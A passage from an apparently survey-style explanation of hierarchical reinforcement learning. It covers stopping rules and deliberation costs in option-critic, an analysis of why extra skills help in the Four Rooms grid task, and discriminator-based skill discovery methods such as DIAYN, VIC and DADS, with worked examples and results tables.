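A steady difference in value can also deprive the weaker skill of most of its practice, even if the manager chooses it as often as before. Suppose the value estimates are exact, skill 1 is worth 0.50, and skill 2 is worth 0.40 but could reach 0.60 with practice. Skill 1's advantage is zero, so its stopping rule does not change. Skill 2's advantage is −0.10, so it becomes more likely to stop. If its stopping probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in every cell, it gets about 1.1 steps of practice on average each time the manager chooses it, instead of 10.

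Kamat and Precup argue that this effect causes a single skill to dominate in option-critic, because the stopping rule suppresses the weaker skill before the agent has explored it properly. They also suspect that noise directly harms performance in walking tasks, where a mistaken stop can switch the agent to a worse skill just when it needs to keep its balance.

### Charging for each stop

Bacon and colleagues noticed in their Atari experiments that skills shrank over time. They added a small margin, $\xi = 0.01$, to the advantage in the update:

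$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big[A_\Omega(s',\omega) + \xi\big]$$

A skill now becomes less likely to stop unless it is more than 0.01 worse than a fresh choice. In Four Rooms, where one extra move lowers the return by 1%, this margin allows for roughly one wasted move. It would not be enough in the noisy example, because the bracketed term would still average −0.015. A margin of 0.03 would be enough, but a skill that is truly worse by 0.02 would then also keep running, because a fixed margin offsets noise and real differences alike.

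Harb and colleagues gave the margin a justification. Choosing a skill takes computation, they argue, while following one that is already running is cheap. They therefore charge the agent a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ for each stop. A skill that always stops after one step pays $\eta$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a skill that continues with probability 0.9 pays only about $0.11\eta$ per step. The bracket in the update becomes

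$$A^{c}_\Omega(s',\omega) + \eta$$

The superscript means that the critic's values also include the costs of future stops. Without those future costs, the formula is the same as Bacon and colleagues' margin.

In Amidar, a maze-like Atari game, an agent without the cost stopped its skills at every step. With the cost, skills ran for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. But the best cost differed between games, as these final scores from the version with future costs show:

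| Game | No cost | $\eta = 0.020$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.030$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 | 777 | 567 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 6,800 | 8,700 | 2,450 |
| Breakout | 395 | 383 | 414 | 392 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 13,970 | 13,630 | 19,745 |

Some of this variation may be due to chance, since Harb and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. They explain that no single cost can suit every game because its effect depends on its size relative to the values it is weighed against, so games with larger rewards need larger costs.

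A switching penalty is easier to set when switching uses up something measurable. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied the method to the language model gpt-oss-20b. The "skill" in their system is the set of experts available to the router, and changing the set can mean loading new experts into memory. Training cut the switch rate from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy. In Four Rooms, choosing a skill only requires looking up a few numbers in a table, so computing time is not a useful guide to how large the penalty should be.

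Longer skills also have drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that an agent committed to a skill cannot change course when the skill turns out to be a poor choice. For agents that plan with a learned model of the world, *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) analyses how small errors in the model compound while a skill runs. The best duration then depends on both the deliberation cost and the size of the errors.

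### A cost that depends on duration

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, tried to avoid tuning $\eta$ by setting it to

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

They describe $n$ as the time spent in a skill, but their algorithm updates it only when a skill stops. It goes up by 1 if the agent has stayed with the same skill and returns to 0 if the skill has changed. (The printed pseudocode also adds the stopping update where option-critic subtracts it. This is probably a misprint, since their gradient formula has the minus sign.)

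The method earned a higher average training reward than plain option-critic in all four control tasks listed in the paper, including 1,287 versus 681 for a simulated four-legged robot. The paper does not compare the method with a well-tuned fixed cost, and it warns that an agent may come to depend too much on one skill.

Sparse rewards make this danger worse. The penalty for stopping starts at 1, which is the most reward the agent can get in an episode of Four Rooms, so no difference in task reward between skills can outweigh it. Every skill then becomes less likely to stop. Because $n$ changes only when a skill stops, a skill that rarely stops can keep its high penalty for a long time.

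### Predictable end states

The Termination Critic removes the task reward from the stopping rule altogether. The skills' policies still learn from reward, but each stopping rule learns to make the skill's final state $X_f$ predictable by minimising its entropy:

$$H(X_f \mid \omega) = -\sum_{x} P_\omega(x)\,\log P_\omega(x)$$

Here $P_\omega(x)$ is the probability that skill $\omega$ ends in state $x$, averaged over the states where it starts. A skill that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0. A skill that starts equally often in 100 cells and stops after one step can end almost anywhere, so its entropy is about 6.6 bits. The objective therefore discourages one-step skills if they start in many places.

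To compute the update, the agent learns a model of where each skill ends. Suppose a skill starts in $x_s$, passes through $x$ and ends in $x_f$. With a sigmoid stopping rule, the parameter for $x$ changes by

$$\Delta\vartheta(x) = \alpha\,\beta_\omega(x)\left[\log\frac{P_\omega(x)}{P_\omega(x_f)} + 1 - \frac{P_\omega(x_f \mid x_s)\,P_\omega(x)}{P_\omega(x_f)\,P_\omega(x \mid x_s)}\right]$$

The logarithm is positive if the skill ends in $x$ more often than in $x_f$. For example, suppose a skill ends in a doorway 40% of the time and in a corner 5% of the time. If it runs past the doorway and ends in the corner, the logarithm is about 2.1, and the skill becomes more likely to stop at the doorway next time. The remaining terms correct for the starting state, and cancel out if the starting state doesn't affect where the skill ends. The skill therefore stops more often in states where it already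 tends to end, whether or not they are useful for the task.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the Termination Critic with the deliberation cost in a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes. The manager could see the goal but the skills could not. With a deliberation cost, stopping probabilities tended towards 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. With the Termination Critic, skills stopped in small regions, and the agent performed better on average throughout learning. That average covers every setting they tried, including poorly chosen deliberation costs, so it shows that the Termination Critic is easier to tune, not that it beats a well-chosen deliberation cost.

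The new skills also made planning faster. But the objective scores each skill separately, so two skills that always end in the same doorway both get a perfect score. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that maximising the mutual information between skill and end state, $H(X_f) - H(X_f \mid \omega)$, would also encourage skills to end in different places. They left out $H(X_f)$ to keep the method simple. The skills in their example did differ, but the goal moved and its location was hidden from the skills, which gave the agent a reason to learn different ones.

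Liu and Jing prove that a stopping rule trained on return adds nothing reliable, and they call both the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic stopgaps. The term fits the deliberation cost better, because the Termination Critic does not train the stopping rule on return.

### The opportunity cost of stopping

Harb and colleagues suggested basing the deliberation cost on missed opportunity. Ammoura and colleagues later took up a version of this idea. In their method, the cost of stopping a skill is its lead over the best alternative:

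$$y(s,\omega) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q_\Omega(s,\omega) - \max_{\omega' \neq \omega} Q_\Omega(s,\omega')\Big\}$$

The values here include the costs of future stops. A network learns to predict $y$, and its prediction $C(s,\omega)$ enters the stopping update, whose bracket becomes

$$C(s',\omega) + \gamma\,A_\Omega(s',\omega)$$

The network learns the cost by reducing its squared error in predicting $y$. It cannot learn the cost by maximising the return, because any cost lowers the return, so the best cost would be zero.

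Suppose again that skills 1 and 2 have values of 0.50 and 0.40 and the manager picks the better one. While skill 1 runs, its advantage is 0 and its cost is 0.10, so it becomes less likely to stop. While skill 2 runs, its advantage is −0.10 and its cost is 0, so it becomes more likely to stop. Apart from the discount factor, the bracketed term is the running skill's value minus its best rival's value, so it can be clearly positive, unlike in plain option-critic.

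This also removes nearly all of the bias in the noisy example, since errors in the two directions now cancel. They would not cancel with four equally good skills, because one of the three skills not in use would look best about three-quarters of the time. The method also does not protect a weak skill that needs practice, because it makes the leading skill last longer and still ends the others early.

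Ammoura and colleagues trained agents with four skills in Four Rooms for 5,000 episodes, then tested each agent on 100 more. The table gives averages over ten random seeds and, for path length, the standard deviation across seeds. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode.

| Cost of stopping | Steps to goal | Stops per episode | Changes of skill per episode | Steps per run of a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
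| None (plain option-critic) | 26.56 ± 9.06 | 17.11 | 7.41 | 1.46 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 32.99 ± 20.55 | 18.45 | 10.30 | 1.73 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.23 ± 8.55 | 11.47 | 5.15 | 2.33 |
| Duration-based | 68.67 ± 36.03 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 27.28 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.11 ± 4.89 | 6.72 | 4.95 | 2.99 |

The duration-based cost prevented termination collapse but made paths about 2.6 times as long. Its skills lasted an average of 27.28 steps, longer than plain option-critic's whole route, and the agent changed skill only about once per episode. The opportunity cost produced the shortest paths, and its skills lasted an average of only 2.99 steps. Its paths were shorter than plain option-critic's by about 2.3 standard errors, which is moderate evidence of an improvement.

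Plain option-critic often stopped a skill only for the manager to choose it again. It averaged 17.11 stops but only 7.41 changes of skill. If we ignore the stops that didn't change the skill, dividing the average path length by the average number of stretches under one skill gives about 3.2 steps per stretch, both with and without the opportunity cost. Skills therefore run longer before stopping with the opportunity cost mainly because the agent makes fewer unnecessary stops, not because it stays with one skill for longer.

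Ammoura and colleagues also tested the method in the pinball game, where they moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the opportunity cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost. But the fixed cost was 0.02 and the duration-based cost can never exceed 1, while reaching the goal earns 10,000 points and each push of the ball loses 5. Unless the rewards were rescaled, both costs were negligible, so the result does not show that the opportunity cost beats a fixed cost of a sensible size.

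### Longer skills can still be identical

None of these remedies would separate two skills with the same policy. A margin or fixed cost makes both skills last longer. The opportunity cost between them is zero because their values are equal. The Termination Critic can give both a perfect score for ending in the same place.

Making skills last longer does not prevent one from dominating either. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, trained agents on simulated movement tasks with two skills and a deliberation cost, which encourages skills to last. In the standard tasks, the agent used one skill to gain momentum at the start of an episode, then used only the other. Adding slippery blocks to a hopping task gave it distinct parts, and the agent kept using both skills. It hopped with one on clear ground and used both to get past a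 block.

Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that their Four Rooms results give no evidence that the skills specialised. They did not report how much each skill was used or how far the skills' actions differed, so their agents could have learned long-lasting skills that all behaved alike. Kamat and Precup's alternative stopping rule takes behaviour into account by making skills more likely to stop where their actions differ most.

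## What extra skills contributed in the Four Rooms task

In Four Rooms, option-critic agents with eight skills reach the goal sooner than agents with one, and the gap grows as moves become less reliable. Liu and Jing found that each skill fails in most of the grid, and that extra skills help because they fail in different places. Their tests led them to reject the interpretation that the agent learns a useful set of skills.

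### Measuring what an agent has learned

Adding skills gives an agent more behaviours that can last several steps, more separate policies, and more options for its manager to choose between. To separate these effects, Liu and Jing trained agents with one, two, four or eight skills for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 moves each. Episodes started in any of the 103 cells other than the goal. The task had five versions. In one, moves always worked. In two, moves sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and in the other two, they sometimes sent it to a random cell anywhere in the grid. Each kind of disturbance was tested at two failure rates. Every condition used the same 350 random seeds, so runs were matched across conditions.

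Step counts recorded during training reflect both what an agent has learned and the random moves it makes to explore. For most comparisons, Liu and Jing therefore froze the trained agent, switched off random moves within skills, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly. An episode that didn't reach the goal counted as 1,000 steps. The manager still chose a random skill 10% of the time, which the calculation included.

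### The gain does not need lasting skills

To test whether duration mattered, Liu and Jing forced every skill to stop after each move. With a reward of −1 per move, agents that learned when to stop their skills needed 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps with one, two, four and eight skills. Agents whose skills were forced to stop needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. The differences between the two kinds of agent were within the margin of error, so extra skills helped just as much when no skill lasted longer than one move.

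Liu and Jing also proved two results about the rule that option-critic's stopping update moves towards. This rule continues a skill only if it is worth more than a fresh choice by the manager. As explained earlier, no skill can meet that condition if the manager always picks the skill with the highest value. If the rule uses the same values as the manager, it therefore stops every skill after every move, and the agent behaves the same as one that is forced to stop.

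The stopping rule can do harm if it doesn't account for the manager's exploration. Suppose a good skill earns 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while a bad skill always earns 0.5. The agent starts by trying each skill twice. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good skill earn 0, so its estimated value is 0. A manager that gives a bonus to rarely tried skills would eventually select the good skill again. But if the bad skill is running, the stopping rule compares the estimates without the bonus, 0.5 and 0, and keeps the bad skill running. The agent never tries the good skill again and earns an average of 0.25 less per step than it would with that skill.

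Over $T$ steps, the expected loss from this rule is at least $(T-2)/64$, while always stopping loses at most about $64 \ln T + 2$. After a million steps, the rule has an expected loss of at least 15,600, compared with at most 890 for always stopping. The bounds show that the rule is worse only after about 44,000 steps. Liu and Jing also give an example in which the rule helps, by preventing exploration of a skill that really is worse. Option-critic's stopping probabilities never reach exactly zero, so unlike the rule in the proof, it would not block a skill forever.

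Training results with the sparse reward fit this account. Over the last 100 episodes, agents with two skills needed 12% to 24% fewer steps with the learned stopping rule than when forced to stop. With four skills the difference was at most 5% either way, and with eight skills the learned rule needed 11% to 37% more steps. Liu and Jing argue that blocking exploration does more harm when there are more skills to explore, but they did not measure how often the rule blocked exploration. The reversal also appears only in these training counts, not in the frozen comparison with a penalty per move.

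### How a skill gets stuck

Liu and Jing trace the failures to how each skill chooses its moves. A skill divides its preference weights by a *temperature* before a softmax turns them into probabilities, so at a low temperature, small differences in weight produce large differences in probability. Bacon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001 in the original experiment, and Liu and Jing kept it, along with a learning rate of 0.25. Each advantage is therefore multiplied by 0.25/0.001 = 250 before it affects the probabilities.

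Suppose a skill is equally likely to make any of the four moves. An advantage of 0.008 for the move it just made raises that move's probability from 25% to 71%. An advantage of 0.032 raises it to 99.9%. In the earlier example of an agent's first success, the advantage was 0.375, which would reduce the other three moves' combined probability to less than $10^{-40}$.

This is harmless if the move is right, but early value estimates are poor. An agent may move away from the goal into a cell that already has a small positive value, before it has learned anything about the better neighbouring cell. The wrong move then gets a positive advantage, and the skill comes to choose it almost every time in that cell. After that, repeating the move produces almost no update. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. They count a skill as "necrotic", or stuck, in a cell if it has settled on a move that no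 optimal policy would make there.

Softmax policies are known to escape slowly from bad choices. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape a wrong action, even with exact gradients. As with a rarely chosen skill, the best action's low probability keeps its updates small. Actions that are even worse than the wrong one also lower the average, which gives the wrong action a positive advantage.

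In theory, a stuck skill can recover. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single repeated choice between actions with different average rewards, softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate. But this can take a very long time. With four actions, all ten runs succeeded at learning rates of 1 and 10, but after a million steps, one in ten was still stuck at a rate of 100 and three in ten at a rate of 1,000. Option-critic's effective rate of 250 is between 100 and 1,000.

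### One skill is enough once it explores

If the skills fail because they stop trying other moves, making them try other moves should fix them. Liu and Jing trained agents with the sparse reward for 500 episodes, then continued training two identical copies of each agent. One copy trained as before, while the other made a random move 10% of the time so that each skill kept trying every move in the cells it visited. Both copies used the same learning rule, and neither made random moves within skills during evaluation.

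With one skill, the unchanged copy needed 306.7 steps at the end of training. The exploring copy needed 156.1 after ten more episodes and 55.4 at the end. It did better in all 350 matched runs. The table also shows a separate experiment with a penalty for each move, in which skills stopped after every move and the exploring agents explored from the start. All figures are averages over the five versions of the task.

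| Skills | Sparse reward, no exploration within skills | Sparse reward, exploration from episode 500 | Cost per move, no exploration within skills | Cost per move, exploration throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

With the sparse reward, an agent with one skill that explores does as well as an agent with eight that don't. With a penalty for each move, the agent with one exploring skill does far better than any other, reaching the goal within the limit 99.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% without exploration. This is strong evidence that the extra skills were making up for a fault in how each skill learned, since fixing it removed the need for them.

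Once skills explore, adding more of them makes the agent worse in the experiment with a per-move penalty. The same amount of experience has to train eight policies instead of one, and the manager has to distinguish between them. In the version with the most frequent random jumps, going from one exploring skill to eight raised the share of cells in which a typical skill was stuck by 21 percentage points and added 135 steps. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in groups of varied agents that share their experience. Each agent can end up worse than one trained alone, partly because it generated little of the shared experience itself.

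### Failures in different places

To see how extra skills help when they don't explore, Liu and Jing counted stuck skills in every cell. They used the cost-per-move reward because the right moves are then those that shorten the route to the goal. The results are from the version of the task with the most frequent random jumps. The values in the column for random moves are calculated, as explained below.

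| Skills | Cells where every skill is stuck | Same figure if skills settled on random moves | Cells where the manager prefers a stuck skill although another works | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

A typical skill was stuck in about 59% of cells whether the agent had one skill or eight, so adding skills did not improve any of them. But the eight skills were rarely all stuck in the same cell. Liu and Jing call this *redundant coverage*, meaning that the skills act as backups for one another. The pattern was similar with the sparse reward, where the share of cells in which every skill was stuck fell from 47.5% to 3.3%.

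The figure of 59% is what one would expect if each skill had settled on its moves at random. A random move is wrong half the time in the 65 cells where two moves shorten the route, and three-quarters of the time in the 38 where only one does. If $K$ skills each settle on a random move independently, the share of cells where all of them are wrong is

$$\frac{65\,(1/2)^K + 38\,(3/4)^K}{103}$$

This formula matches the measured shares to within 0.2 percentage points. By this measure, the skills' choices were no better than chance after 1,000 episodes, probably because value estimates start at zero, which is too high when every move is penalized. Moves that a skill has hardly tried then look better than moves it has tried more, and the skill can settle on a hardly tried move before learning where it leads.

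The formula also suggests a different explanation for how the failures overlap. All eight skills were stuck in 3.9% of cells, whereas eight independent skills would all be stuck in only 1.5% if every cell were equally difficult. Liu and Jing attribute the difference to the skills' shared training, but it could arise without it. The formula gives 3.9% even for skills that fail independently, because all eight are much more likely to be wrong in cells with only one right move.

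To summarise the overlap, Liu and Jing calculate an effective number of independent skills, $\kappa$, from

$$P(\text{all stuck}) = P(\text{one stuck})^{\kappa}$$

For eight skills, $\kappa$ is 6.2 with a penalty for each move and 4.1 with the sparse reward. The paper concludes that a set of skills is worth about half as many independent attempts, but this fits only the sparse-reward figure.

With eight skills, at least one works in 96% of cells, but the manager's preferred skill works in only 53%, not much better than the 41% it would get by choosing at random. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from the manager choosing the wrong skill.

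The manager's random choices probably explain part of the improvement in steps. The evaluation switched off exploration within skills, but the manager still chose a skill at random 10% of the time. If its preferred skill is stuck in a cell and only one of the other seven works, the manager will pick the working skill about once in 80 choices, which is slow but eventually gets the agent out. Random choices don't help an agent with only one skill, because the manager can only pick that skill.

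### Distinct skills without specialisation

These skills had not collapsed into one behaviour. Two skills that settle on random moves choose different moves in 75% of cells, so a measure that compares their actions would rate them as very different. But neither has learned to do anything useful, such as leaving a room by a particular doorway. A high diversity score and a return that rises with the number of skills are therefore not enough to show that skills have specialised.

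Skills that behaved alike would have done worse here, because eight copies of one skill would all be stuck in the same 59% of cells and the agent would perform as if it had only one. This is consistent with the proof that identical skills can be optimal, which concerns agents that have already learned the best behaviour. These agents had learned their skills so badly that differences between the skills helped.

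In Nachum and colleagues' study, differences between policies helped agents collect better experience during training. In Four Rooms, the extra skills still served as useful backups after training, because the individual skills remained faulty.

Liu and Jing suggest judging methods for diversifying skills by how much they raise $\kappa$ for a given number of skills. This would measure how well some skills work where others fail, but it could favour useless skills. The four single-direction skills described earlier would leave no cell without a working skill, the best possible result, even though each would be wrong in 59% of cells on average.

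Liu and Jing do not report how often the manager used each skill, so the study doesn't show whether it came to rely mostly on one. Even with redundant coverage, the manager could have used one skill most of the time and switched to the others only where that skill was stuck.

### Larger tasks and other settings

The test for stuck skills requires knowing the right moves in every cell, which is possible in a grid of 103 cells but not in most tasks. The temperature of 0.001 is also extreme. Ammoura and colleagues trained plain option-critic agents at a temperature of 0.01 for five times as many episodes, and those agents always reached the goal in testing. Because the training length also differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, but it shows that option-critic can perform better than it did here.

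Liu and Jing also trained neural networks on two continuous versions of Four Rooms. The agent moved directly in the first version and controlled its acceleration in the second. With one skill and no added exploration, agents needed 977 steps in the first version and 970 in the second. Random moves reduced these numbers to 299 and 250, and an entropy bonus for varied actions reduced them to 207 and 156. With the entropy bonus, agents with eight skills were slower than agents with one, needing 260 and 221 steps.

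The acceleration task used a temperature of 0.5, so a single skill can fail without an extreme temperature. But these tests are weaker evidence than the grid experiments because they used 50 seeds instead of 350 and counted steps during training, when agents were still exploring. In the direct-movement task, the agents with an entropy bonus also had a temperature of 1 instead of 0.001, so the higher temperature may explain part of the improvement. Liu and Jing also had no list of right moves, so they could not check whether the networks' skills were stuck in the same way or failed in different places.

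The experiments also kept the goal in one place, so they do not show why option-critic recovered faster than single-level agents when Bacon and colleagues moved the goal. Backup skills could be the reason, since a move that was wrong for the old goal may be right for the new one. It would help to compare how well a single skill that explores and a set of eight skills recover after the goal moves.

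## Rewarding skills that can be told apart by the states they reach

Exploration made each skill in Four Rooms better, but it gave the agent no reason to learn several different ones. A more direct remedy is an intrinsic reward for skills that are distinguishable. If an observer can tell from the agent's position which skill is running, the skills must lead to different places. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al.) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method of this kind.

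### The discriminator reward

DIAYN trains skills before the agent has a task. Training repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, pick a skill $z$ at random, with every skill equally likely.
2. Run that skill for the whole episode.
3. Train a discriminator to name the skill from each state $s$ that the agent visited. Its output $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to skill $z$ in that state.
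4. Update the skill so that it earns more of the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of picking the skill, which is 1/8 if there are eight. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. With eight skills, the rewards are:

| Probability that the discriminator gives the running skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.08 |
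| 90% | 1.97 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 12.5% (chance) | 0 |
| 1% | −2.53 |

The reward is at most $\log 8$, or about 2.08, because no probability exceeds 100%. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skill and state, $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$, and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are exact.

This reward amplifies small differences between skills. Suppose an agent has two skills, and 60% of visits to some cell come from skill 1. An accurate discriminator then gives skill 1 a reward of $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ there and skill 2 a reward of $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$. Skill 1 becomes more likely to return to the cell and skill 2 more likely to avoid it. A task reward, by contrast, reinforces the same behaviour whichever skill is running. Identical skills must first diverge by chance, because the discriminator cannot distinguish them and the reward is zero everywhere.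 After that, the difference grows even in a task that one skill could solve alone.

When all skills are equally likely, $\log p(z)$ is constant, but the reward still needs this term. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and an agent that could end its episode early, for example by falling over, would do so as soon as possible.

DIAYN also adds a small bonus for random actions. A skill that moves randomly must keep some distance from the others to remain identifiable. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that on an open grid, two skills that each occupy half of the cells earn the maximum reward without this bonus and nearly the maximum with it. The bonus favours short borders between the areas that skills occupy, such as doorways. In Four Rooms, four ideal skills would therefore occupy roughly one room each.

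### A signal before the first success

Unlike a sparse task reward, the discriminator reward can be non-zero on every step, so skills can improve long before the agent first reaches the goal.

Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots with this reward alone. A two-legged running robot, the half-cheetah, learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. On two simple control tasks, some of the skills solved the task although the agent never received the task reward. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) reports a similar result with a different diversity objective. Agents learned to hop and walk in two standard tasks after the researchers set the task reward to zero.

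Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether such skills help with sparse rewards by training a manager to choose among already trained skills. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to walk to five waypoints in order, with a reward only at each waypoint. The manager, which chose a new skill every 100 steps, did better than three single-level methods, one of which had an exploration bonus. The agent did better still when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass, but the researchers then had to decide in advance which differences would matter.

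They also took the best skill for each of three movement tasks and continued training it on the task reward. These skills learned faster than new policies. However, the comparison leaves out the steps spent learning the skills, so it shows a saving only if those steps don't count or if the same skills are used for many tasks.

### From final states to single moves

DIAYN built on Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which was designed to find as many distinct outcomes as an agent can reliably reach. VIC's discriminator predicts the skill from its first and last states, and the skill receives one reward when it stops. VIC therefore counts two routes from the same start to the same doorway as the same skill, whereas DIAYN could count them as different if they passed through different cells.

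Gregor and colleagues tested VIC with 30 skills in a grid where a random push followed 20% of moves. With 30 skills, the mutual information between skill and final state could be at most $\log 30$, or 3.40 nats. Different skills learned to go to different small areas. This version used a simple linear model, and training failed when the researchers substituted neural networks. They suspected that the reward was too noisy and changed too much as the discriminator learned. They got training to work by holding the reward fixed while the policy learned, then holding the policy fixed while they updated the reward.

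In its full form, VIC also learns the probability of picking each skill, and picks those with high rewards more often. This caused the tenfold drop in the effective number of skills described earlier, not the use of final states alone to compute rewards. VIC can also keep the probabilities equal, as Gregor and colleagues did in the 30-skill experiment. DIAYN always keeps them equal, and rewards skills on every step.

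A third method, DADS, distinguishes skills by how they change the state. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, train a model $q(s' \mid s, z)$ to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state and the skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for $L$ randomly drawn skills:

$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

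Suppose four skills start in the middle of a room and each usually moves in its own direction. The model gives a 91% probability that the "right" skill enters the cell to the right, and 3% for each of the others. Averaging over all four skills gives a denominator of 25%, so its reward for entering that cell is $\log(0.91/0.25) = 1.29$, close to the ceiling of $\log 4 = 1.39$. With DIAYN, the skills earn nothing in the starting cell because all four visit it equally often, but DADS can distinguish skills that pass through the same cell if they leave it in different directions.

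| Method | What identifies the skill | When the skill is rewarded | How training picks skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | Its last state, given its first | Once, at the end | With learned or fixed probabilities |
| DIAYN | Each state it visits | On every step | At random, all equally likely |
| DADS | Each move, given the current state | On every step | At random, from a fixed distribution |

DADS also favours skills with predictable results. Sharma and colleagues trained ant skills with DADS and DIAYN, giving both methods the ant's position, and then trained the same kind of manager on each set. The manager learned to reach goals with the DADS skills but not with the DIAYN skills. Repeated runs of one DIAYN skill ended in widely scattered places, so the manager could not use it to move the ant reliably to a chosen place. This is good evidence that distinguishable skills are not necessarily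 useful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a sparse reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. A single-level agent could not navigate to the goal. For goals up to about 20 metres away, a planner using DADS skills did about as well as it did with a dense reward. But the planner could calculate the reward for simulated routes, so it did not have to find the goal by chance first. The result shows that predictable skills help with planning, but it is weaker evidence about a manager that learns from sparse rewards alone.

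### How skills can score well and go nowhere

The ceiling leaves little incentive to spread skills out once the discriminator can identify them. With eight skills and a discriminator that already assigns 90% probability to the correct one, perfect identification adds only 0.11 nats per step, about 5% of the ceiling. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that slight differences are enough to distinguish skills, and intended the bonus for random actions to push skills further apart. In the experiments in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery via Recurrent Skill Training* (Jiang, Gao and Chen, 2022), DIAYN and DADS still tended to produce skills in which the robot held a pose instead of travelling.

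The reward can also discourage exploration, as Gregor and colleagues noticed in VIC. When a skill enters a new cell, the discriminator has not yet been trained on that cell. If it gives all eight skills equal probability, the reward is 0, compared with 1.97 in a familiar cell where it gives the correct skill a probability of 90%. If it favors another skill and gives the correct one only 2%, the reward is −1.83. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of several such methods, describes this as a penalty for visiting unseen states. Training the discriminator on the new cell would remove the penalty, but by then the skill may have learned to avoid the cell.

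Jiang and colleagues found that agents can even abandon places they have already explored. They call this "exploration degradation", and explain it with a grid of four cells numbered 0 to 3, where cell 3 is diagonally opposite the start:

1. Two skills start in cell 0. Skill 1 visits cells 2 and 3, and skill 2 visits cells 1 and 3.
2. A perfect discriminator identifies skill 1 in cell 2 and skill 2 in cell 1, so each skill earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ there. In cell 3 it can only guess, so both earn 0.
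3. Skill 1 learns to stay in cell 2 and skill 2 to stay in cell 1. Neither visits cell 3 again.

A doorway can have the same effect on a larger scale. If several skills pass through it, they become harder to tell apart there, so training may settle on skills that stay in the first room even though the agent has already visited the second.

Eysenbach and colleagues had tested a similar layout with the opposite result. Their skills started in a narrow hallway and learned to leave it for a large room, although they overlapped on the way. The results probably differ because of how much reward the skills could get by staying. In the hallway they had no space to separate, so leaving it raised their later rewards. In a maze whose first room is large enough for all the skills, crossing a shared doorway lowers their reward, and the maximum reward on the other side is no higher.

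Even skills that reach many different states may be useless for the task, because the reward does not depend on the task. For example, a half-cheetah scores well if it learns five distinguishable ways to fall over. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a hierarchy that does not suit the task can slow learning or lead to a worse policy, so such skills may be worse than none. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) argues that all information-based rewards have a related problem, in which an agent may keep flipping a switch with many settings because each setting has an immediate and predictable result. Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this and proposes limiting the agent's energy, so that it has to leave the switch to recharge. This is a research proposal without experimental results so far.

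### Training one skill at a time

Jiang and colleagues attribute exploration degradation to training all the skills in parallel. Their alternative, recurrent skill training, updates one skill for several rounds while the others stay fixed, then moves to the next and eventually returns to the first. It also replaces the discriminator with a measure of how familiar each state is to each skill.

To measure familiarity, they give every skill two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output in the states that the skill visits. The prediction error $e_j(s')$ is small in states that skill $j$ visits often and large elsewhere. The reward for skill $i$, with $N$ skills in total, is

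$$r_i = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-\alpha\, e_j(s')}\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With two skills, this is simply $\alpha$ times the other skill's error. A cell that no skill has visited now earns a high reward instead of a penalty, and the ceiling of $\log N$ is gone.

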